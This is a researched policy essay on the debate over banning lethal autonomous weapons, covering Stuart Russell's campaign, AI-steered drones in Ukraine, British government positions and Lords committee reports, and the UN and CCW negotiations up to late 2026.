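More recent appeals have treated weapons as one of several dangers of AI. In September 2025 more than 200 public figures backed the Global Call for AI Red Lines, which Russell's research centre at Berkeley organised with two other groups. They asked governments to agree on binding limits to AI by the end of 2026, and the proposed prohibitions included lethal autonomous weapons, according to *Global Call for Binding AI Red Lines by 2026*. CADE's *Global initiative calls for binding AI red lines by 2026*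 lists the British-born AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton and the actor Stephen Fry among the supporters. After the CCW failed to open treaty negotiations in November 2026, the Future of Life Institute called for campaigners to take the issue elsewhere in *Negotiations on Slaughterbots conclude with frustration* (2026).

The letters are good evidence that many AI researchers oppose these weapons, but weaker evidence about how a war would go. Few of the signatories were experts in warfare, and people who disagreed had no reason to sign.

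### Slaughterbots and the Kargu-2

Russell narrated and helped to make "Slaughterbots", a 2017 short film in which swarms of tiny drones hunt down people for political reasons. In *Reith, Russell, and the Robots*, Keith Scott of De Montfort University in Leicester called it a deliberately extreme vision that owed more to the television series *Black Mirror* than to reasoned analysis. Russian commentators dismissed the technology as 30 years away.

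Russell answered the Russians by pointing to the Kargu. He said that the Turkish firm STM had produced it three weeks after they dismissed the idea of such a weapon. STM advertised "autonomous hit" capabilities, face recognition and the tracking of human targets. When Russell raised this at a CCW meeting in May 2023, the Turkish ambassador read out a prepared statement accusing the international community of slander. The ambassador said that the Kargu had never been autonomous and that nobody had ever claimed it was. Russell had kept a copy of the original advertisements from the Internet Archive, and in June he told the peers that he was still waiting for a reply.

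The advertisements show what STM claimed, but they don't prove that the drone could do it. Scott accepts that someone used a Kargu-2 in Libya, but that doesn't show that it picked its own victims there. The Kargu is also the size of a football, much larger than the drones in the film. It makes the Russian estimate of 30 years look far too long, but it doesn't show that anyone could build the film's swarms, hide them and get them past a city's defences.

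### The Reith Lecture and its critic

In 2021 Russell became the first computer scientist chosen to give the BBC's annual Reith Lectures, according to CHAI's *Stuart Russell Chosen As 2021 BBC Reith Lecturer* (2021). The second of his four lectures was about AI in warfare. He gave it in Manchester on 3 November, and the BBC broadcast it on 8 December.

According to a published summary, *Stuart Russell's 2021 Reith Lectures on 'Living with Artificial Intelligence'*, Russell thought the main drawback of autonomous weapons was that everyone would eventually be able to get cheap ones, which would make conflict and escalation more likely. He was still optimistic about a ban, and cited existing treaties on nuclear, chemical and biological weapons, landmines and blinding lasers. The programme description in Castbox's *AI in warfare* (2021) says he also argued for a system of global control. The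 £6 price and the inspection scheme come from his evidence to the Lords 18 months later.

Scott objected that the BBC had presented one side of a debate as expert opinion. He timed the broadcast and found that Russell spoke for 42 minutes and 41 seconds, or about 74% of it. A senior air force officer, the head of AI at the Ministry of Defence's research laboratory and a former defence official now in industry had less than five minutes between them. That split doesn't seem unreasonable for a lecture. Scott's objection to the lecture's scope is stronger, because the BBC had promised a talk on AI in warfare, but Russell left out logistics, such as driverless supply trucks, and the use of AI to plan battles and help commanders make decisions.

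The 2026 war between the United States, Israel and Iran supports Scott's view that such software is important, though perhaps not Scott's view of its benefits. In Gulf News' *Can humans stay in control as AI transforms modern warfare?* (2026), Jean-Marc Rickli of the Geneva Centre for Security Policy cited the war as an example of AI's growing role in generating targets and said the Americans had engaged as many as 1,000 targets a day.

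Scott also called it "arguably naïve" to stop all research, because adversaries would carry on and nobody would learn how to defend against them. Russell has since described his position differently. Referring back to the lecture, he told the peers that he was not questioning the morality of defence research in general, and that it was hardly moral to refuse to help protect people whom your taxes pay to die for you. He also thought trying to contain software was futile, and said that a ban should cover the physical weapons. That would leave scientists free to study defences. Scott's reading has some basis in the 2018 pledge, though, since its signatories refused to support development.

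### How inspectors would check

Lord Lisvane, who chaired the committee, asked how weapons inspectors could measure autonomy if it consisted only of lines of code. Russell agreed that this was difficult, since a government could reprogram every drone once the inspectors had left. He therefore proposed rules for the hardware of piloted weapons. Manufacturers would have to leave an "air gap", a physical separation between the drone's computer and the circuit that drops the grenade or launches the missile, so that new software alone could not turn the drone into an autonomous weapon. Inspectors would also compare the number of piloted weapons with the number of piloting stations. A factory that made 100,000 drones and 50 stations would look suspicious. Finally, states would control civilian parts that someone might divert into weapons, much as the Chemical Weapons Convention controls the ingredients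 of poison gas.

The air gap works for a drone that drops a grenade, but many attack drones crash into the target and explode. If a computer steers such a drone, the computer determines what the drone destroys, even if it isn't connected to the detonator. A treaty could require the pilot to arm the explosive over a separate radio link just before impact, but the enemy could jam that link too. Counting stations is also less informative for single-use drones, because one crew may lawfully use hundreds of them.

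Buyers have already evaded controls on parts. Ruberry (2026) reported in *Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians* that the Nvidia computer in the Russian drone that hit the Ukrainian petrol station is not on sale in Russia but is available through resale markets. Still, rewiring 100,000 drones in secret is much harder than sending them a software update, so Russell's scheme might expose a very large programme even if it missed a small one.

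### Small-scale autonomy in Ukraine

If the software for autonomous weapons will spread anyway, terrorists could use it to convert civilian drones, as Isis converted piloted ones. Russell's case for a ban on hardware depends partly on his claim, made to the peers in 2023, that autonomy would give terrorists "no particular advantage" in such small attacks, because human pilots would be more effective for the foreseeable future. Autonomy would become dangerous only with mass production, which a ban could prevent.

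Kallenborn had already mentioned a problem with this on their 2021 podcast. An enemy can jam the link between a drone and its pilot, but an autonomous drone doesn't need the link. This advantage applies to a single drone as much as to a swarm.

The war in Ukraine has largely borne him out. *Jamming tvinger frem KI-droner i Ukraina* (Valle, June 2026), published in a Norwegian engineering magazine, reported that people still flew the drones by hand, but that neural networks recognised objects and, because of jamming, steered the last stretch to the target. A drone regiment's analyst said in 24 Канал's *Навіть попри те, що росіяни глушать зв'язок* (2026) that by August Ukraine was increasingly using drones that could finish an attack after losing contact with the operator. The software can also help before the link fails. A soldier quoted in Мартищенко's *«Знайшов – уразив. Уже без оператора»*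 said that the AI could detect a target a kilometre away and mark it with a square when the pilot might not see it at all.

Russia has gone further in at least one case. The drone that hit the petrol station in Zaporizhzhia on 6 July 2026 was a Molniya with an experimental targeting system, according to The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026). Rosenquist (2026), in *Autonomous Weapons Are a Global Threat to Civilians and Require International Cooperation*, wrote that operators sent the drone to the area and that the AI reportedly chose the target. Even if Sparrow is right that a person chose the petrol station, autonomy was useful to someone launching a single drone.

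Russell was wrong about small attacks wherever the defenders can jam, but right that people would remain better at much of the work, since pilots still do most of the flying. Valle's article describes full autonomy as perhaps possible but hardly desirable for an army. A terrorist attacking a city with no jammers would gain less from autonomy than a soldier at the front would.

The mistake matters most for the treaty, because armies now have a strong reason to put target-recognition computers in ordinary piloted drones and let those computers steer. If factories build such drones by the hundred thousand, they will be making much of the hardware that Russell wants to ban, for a purpose that few governments at war would give up. In November 2026, Agence France-Presse reported in the article that quoted Rickli that fully autonomous weapons were not yet in widespread use, though analysts had noted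 that Russia had deployed them in Ukraine and the United States had deployed them in attacks on Iran.

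## The British government's case against a treaty, and the Lords committees

The British government accepts much of what the scientists say. Ministers have promised meaningful human control over weapons and said that nobody can transfer accountability to a machine. But they deny that either principle requires a new treaty. *The Government Response to the Report by the House of Lords* (2024) gives their fullest explanation, in reply to the committee that had heard Sharkey and Russell the previous June.

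### The case at its strongest

Ministers argued that existing law was sufficient. International humanitarian law binds commanders whatever weapon they use, so anyone who deploys a weapon in a way that breaches it is already acting illegally. Officials wrote in the UK Government's *Input to UN Secretary-General's Report on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems (LAWS)* that there was "no gap" for a treaty to fill. They cited the duty to review new weapons under Article 36 and the duty to provide commanders with legal advisers under Article 82 of the same protocol. Like Arkin, they thought that autonomy could protect civilians by giving commanders better evidence and making their decisions more timely.

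The government also looks for human control over a longer period than many campaigners do. When a missile is seconds away from a ship, nobody has time to deliberate, but officials have already set policy, engineers have tested the ship's gun, and commanders have set parameters that limit what it will do. Afterwards, investigators can examine what happened and engineers can change the system. The government calls this "context-appropriate human involvement", and would allow more autonomy in a battle at sea or in high-speed air defence than in a crowded city.

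Ministers had two reasons for refusing to define autonomous weapons. They expected campaigners to treat any official definition as the starting point for a ban, which they called a threat to British defence interests while Russia was fighting in Ukraine. They also feared that a definition based on what a weapon can do would cover systems whose controls stop them from ever acting autonomously. The second problem is a real difficulty, and it is why Russell's inspection scheme concentrates on hardware.

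Finally, ministers expected adversaries to use legal instruments to hold back legitimate British research while developing unsafe weapons themselves. Similarly, they call the CCW's consensus rule "crucial" because they want every country likely to build these weapons to negotiate the rules and be bound by them.

The argument about adversaries proves less than ministers suggest. A state that would cheat on a new treaty might also break the existing law on which Britain relies. Britain has already joined bans on landmines and cluster munitions that the United States, Russia and China have not joined. But Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states gave notice in 2025 that they would leave the landmine treaty, so one-sided restraint has less appeal for countries near Russia.

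The government's legal argument is stronger, but it relies on weapons reviews. Sharkey thinks it is almost impossible to review an autonomous weapon properly, and ministers conceded that systems which keep learning may pose "particular challenges". If reviewers can't predict what a weapon will do, a rule against unlawful use gives a commander little guidance. The claim that there is "no gap" in existing law also doesn't address Moyes's proposal, because his ban on weapons that target people would deliberately go beyond that law.

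### What Britain means by "autonomous"

For years the Ministry of Defence used the word "autonomous" only for a system "capable of understanding higher-level intent and direction". An officer could tell such a system to secure a valley, for example, and it would work out what that involved. A munition that finds and attacks radars by itself would not have counted as autonomous, because it cannot understand orders of that kind.

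The ministry's definition helps explain Michael Fallon's answer to AI researchers in 2016 that it was too soon for a ban. The researchers were thinking of weapons that engineers could build within years, but no weapon yet met the ministry's definition. Russell complained to the peers in 2023 that the British wording ruled out only weapons that might never exist. He was right about its effect, since a government could keep a promise not to build machines that understand intent and still build everything he and Sharkey oppose.

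Sharkey gave evidence to an earlier House of Lords committee, which studied artificial intelligence in general in 2017 and 2018. In April 2018 the committee concluded that the British definition of autonomous weapons was "clearly out of step" with those of most other governments, and that this limited the part Britain could play in international debates. It asked the government to convene military and AI experts and agree on new wording within eight months. The Ministry of Defence declined to change its definition.

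By the time of the 2023 inquiry, the ministry had no operational definition of autonomous weapons. Officials explained that such terms "have acquired a meaning beyond their literal interpretation" and that a narrow definition could soon be out of date. The Artificial Intelligence in Weapons Systems Committee proposed two definitions. Its definition of a "fully" autonomous weapon was close to the American one that Sharkey had quoted to the members. It defined a "partially" autonomous weapon as one with varying degrees of autonomy in critical functions such as identifying or engaging a target.

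The definition of partial autonomy is very broad, and would cover the Ukrainian drones that steer themselves only on the last stretch. Neither definition would determine which weapons to ban. Ministers rejected both, even though they acknowledged that the committee had not intended them for that purpose.

Yet Britain does have a working definition of "fully autonomous". In its submission to the UN, the UK Government said that it had no fully autonomous weapons and no intention of developing them, meaning weapons that operate without context-appropriate human involvement, or outside human responsibility and accountability. It also said that nobody can remove human responsibility, whatever a weapon's level of autonomy. If so, no weapon could operate outside it, and the second part of the promise rules out nothing. The first part commits the government to as much human involvement as the context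 requires, and the government decides how much that is. A machine no longer has to understand anything to count as fully autonomous, but Russell's objection to the old wording still largely applies.

In September 2026 nearly 130 countries agreed on a text defining lethal autonomous weapons systems, according to Geo News' *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026). The CCW's expert group works by consensus, so Britain could have blocked the text but did not. The agreement makes it harder to argue that a definition is impractical. It also bears out the ministers' prediction, because the agency report described the text as a first step towards talks on a possible treaty.

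### What the 2023 committee asked for

The committee published its report, *Proceed with Caution*, on 1 December 2023. Its main recommendations on autonomous weapons met with very different answers.

| The committee's request | The government's answer |
|---|---|
| Adopt definitions of fully and partially autonomous weapons | Refused |
| Lead efforts to agree swiftly on an international instrument prohibiting weapons that cannot comply with the law | Existing law is effective; Britain will stay active in the CCW |
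| Build meaningful human control into every AI-enabled autonomous weapon that Britain deploys | Agreed, by way of context-appropriate human involvement |
| Show Parliament that Article 36 reviews work for these weapons, and set thresholds for a new review | Reviews will adapt, and a material change would justify a new one; no thresholds given |
| Avoid the sole-ownership fallacy and protect British systems from attack | Work is under way on resilience and countermeasures |
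| Defend the public against armed groups with autonomous weapons, and limit the spread of the parts | A Home Office unit handles drones; existing export controls will apply where appropriate |
| Lead efforts to prohibit AI in nuclear command, control and communications | Humans will keep political control of nuclear weapons; no promise to exclude AI |

The committee wanted an "effective international instrument" but left its legal form open, so this was not necessarily support for the campaigners. Lord Lisvane, who had chaired the inquiry, later told the House that the result could be a binding treaty or non-binding measures that clarified existing law.

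The members also stopped well short of the ban the scientists wanted. They would have prohibited only weapons that do not comply with international humanitarian law, and the government could fairly reply that the law already forbids their use. They did not recommend Moyes's ban on targeting people or Russell's limits on hardware, although their concern about parts was close to Russell's. They expected Britain to deploy autonomous weapons, and thought these might bring "significant strategic benefits", including stronger deterrence. They were bolder about nuclear command, and wanted to keep AI out of it altogether.

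The committee's report included Russell's phrase "sole-ownership fallacy". Russell argues that because everyone will get these weapons, governments should stop mass production, but the committee concluded from the same idea that Britain must learn to withstand them. Ministers answered in the same terms. The prospect of enemy autonomous weapons was already one of their reasons for opposing a ban. They agree with Russell that adversaries want the weapons, but are much less confident that a treaty could keep the numbers down.

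### The Lords debate

When the House of Lords debated the report on 19 April 2024, the committee's own members were divided. According to Hansard (2024), Lisvane gave the government "two cheers". He welcomed its commitments on human control and on training for operators of AI-enabled systems, but said it needed to define autonomous weapons if Britain was to be a more serious player. He also wanted it to press for an early international agreement, and thought reports that Israel was using AI to identify targets in Gaza showed how urgent this was.

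Lord Browne, a former Labour defence secretary, spent most of his speech on the lack of a definition of autonomous weapons. He compared trying to regulate them without one to making a suit for a man whose measurements are secret and whose existence is only a rumour. He cited Russell's evidence that vagueness was damaging co-operation between governments. He also cited another witness, Mariarosaria Taddeo, who feared that unscrupulous states could develop autonomous weapons without calling them that.

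Lord Hamilton, a former Conservative defence minister, had signed the report but distanced himself from part of it. He was "absolutely certain" that states would not tighten international humanitarian law. He had not understood why the committee heard so many witnesses from Stop Killer Robots. He recalled that when members asked these witnesses about the Phalanx gun, the witnesses said their objections did not apply to it. Hamilton thought the Royal Navy was probably using Phalanx in automatic mode at that moment to protect sailors in the Red Sea from Houthi missiles.

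Lord Houghton, a former chief of the defence staff, was harsher about the evidence. He called some of the expert witnesses "technical doom-mongers" and said that others had turned a practical problem of managing a battlefield into an enormously complicated ethical one. He declared advisory roles with three companies interested in military AI, including Thales. In his view, the committee had come to see how well the armed forces of "more civilised societies" already regulate lethal force. This argument somewhat weakens Sharkey's fears about British commanders, but it doesn't address Russell's main fear, which is about people who ignore such rules.

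### Does Britain follow Washington?

Russell regarded Britain as a good-faith participant in the diplomacy. Sharkey was more critical, complaining in his 2023 evidence that Britain follows Washington and that ministers treat their own restraint as a reason not to support a ban. If Britain really doesn't want autonomous weapons, it should lose little by outlawing them, and it would gain if others gave them up too.

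Britain's record gives Russell's view some support. In March 2023 Britain co-sponsored draft articles that included measures to prevent weapons that by their nature could not be used lawfully. Two months later it joined 51 other states in a statement that existing law automatically prohibits some weapons. It has also continued to take part in the talks, and was among the 26 countries that spoke most often at the expert group's March 2026 session, according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026), a tally by Stop Killer Robots' research arm. But the 2023 draft articles also fit Sharkey's description, because the United States co-sponsored them and they largely applied existing law.

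Britain's votes at the UN don't establish its position on a treaty. Shortly before the General Assembly first voted on autonomous weapons, in 2023, British campaigners complained that the government would not reveal its position, in a statement published by UNA-UK, a charity that supports the UN. Britain then voted for the resolution, which passed on 22 December by 152 votes to 4, with 11 abstentions (Human Rights Watch, 2024). The resolution acknowledged "serious challenges and concerns" about new military technology but did not commit anyone to a treaty.

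Labour took office in July 2024 and kept the main lines of the policy it inherited. That November Lord Coaker, a defence minister, confirmed in a written answer to Parliament, the Ministry of Defence's *Autonomous Weapons* (2024), that Britain and 161 other states had backed a second resolution at the committee stage. The full Assembly passed it on 2 December by 166 votes to 3, with 15 abstentions, according to the roll call in the UN General Assembly's *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2024). Belarus, North Korea and Russia voted against. Ukraine, Poland and the Baltic states abstained, so Britain was more willing to support the resolution than several of the governments with most to fear from Russia. But the United States also voted in favour, so the vote doesn't show that Britain was independent of Washington or that it wanted a binding treaty.

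Labour has continued to push for more military AI. Its Strategic Defence Review of June 2025 called for much wider use of AI and uncrewed systems across the armed forces.

### The Geneva decision of November 2026

Pressure for a treaty had grown by the time CCW members met for their review conference in November 2026. Automated Decision Research had counted 76 states ready to negotiate from the expert group's text. Seventy of them belonged to the CCW, a majority of its members. In the autumn, 163 states backed a new General Assembly resolution, according to Stop Killer Robots' *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*. In *US will say "no" to global ban on killer robots* (Edwards, 2026), the campaign's director said that only about a dozen states, including the United States, Israel and Russia, opposed a legally binding instrument.

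Those few were enough to weaken the result. After negotiating through the night, the 128 participating states agreed on 21 November to start drafting an international instrument over the next two years. The Brussels Times' *UN reaches agreement at conference on 'killer robots'* (2026) reported that nearly 100 countries had wanted to negotiate a binding ban, but the United States and Russia opposed this. The conference chair, Julien Thöni, said that states still had to work out which weapons they could ban under international humanitarian law and which they should regulate. An Associated Press story, carried by Arab News as *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026), described the decision mainly as an extension of the discussions. Both descriptions are reasonable, because governments have agreed to write rules but have not agreed on whether the rules will be binding.

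Britain did not block the decision, which is close to what it had already accepted. In 2023 it had joined the consensus on a mandate to formulate elements of an instrument "without prejudging its nature". The new decision keeps the work in the CCW, preserves the consensus rule and still leaves the legal form open. The United States and Russia are still taking part, as Britain thinks they must, but the consensus rule allowed them to dilute what most of the other members wanted.

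### Burnham's call for human control

On 30 November, nine days after the Geneva decision, the prime minister, Andy Burnham, called for nations to agree that "humans must always retain control over AI systems". The Prime Minister's Office's announcement, *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), does not mention weapons or military uses of AI, although Burnham's words, read literally, would include weapons. He was worried about AI systems that could improve themselves without human direction. He promised to seek a "Manchester Compact" on AI safety during Britain's presidency of the G20 in 2027. Its guardrails would mostly concern the companies developing the most advanced models.

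So the statement doesn't change British policy on autonomous weapons. Extending it to cover those weapons wouldn't settle the argument with the scientists either, because ministers already say that humans must control weapons. The dispute is about what counts as control. One of Burnham's guardrails is that people can tell when an AI system is going wrong and step in. A weapon might meet that standard even if its operator had only a few seconds to call off an attack, an arrangement Sharkey considers unacceptable.
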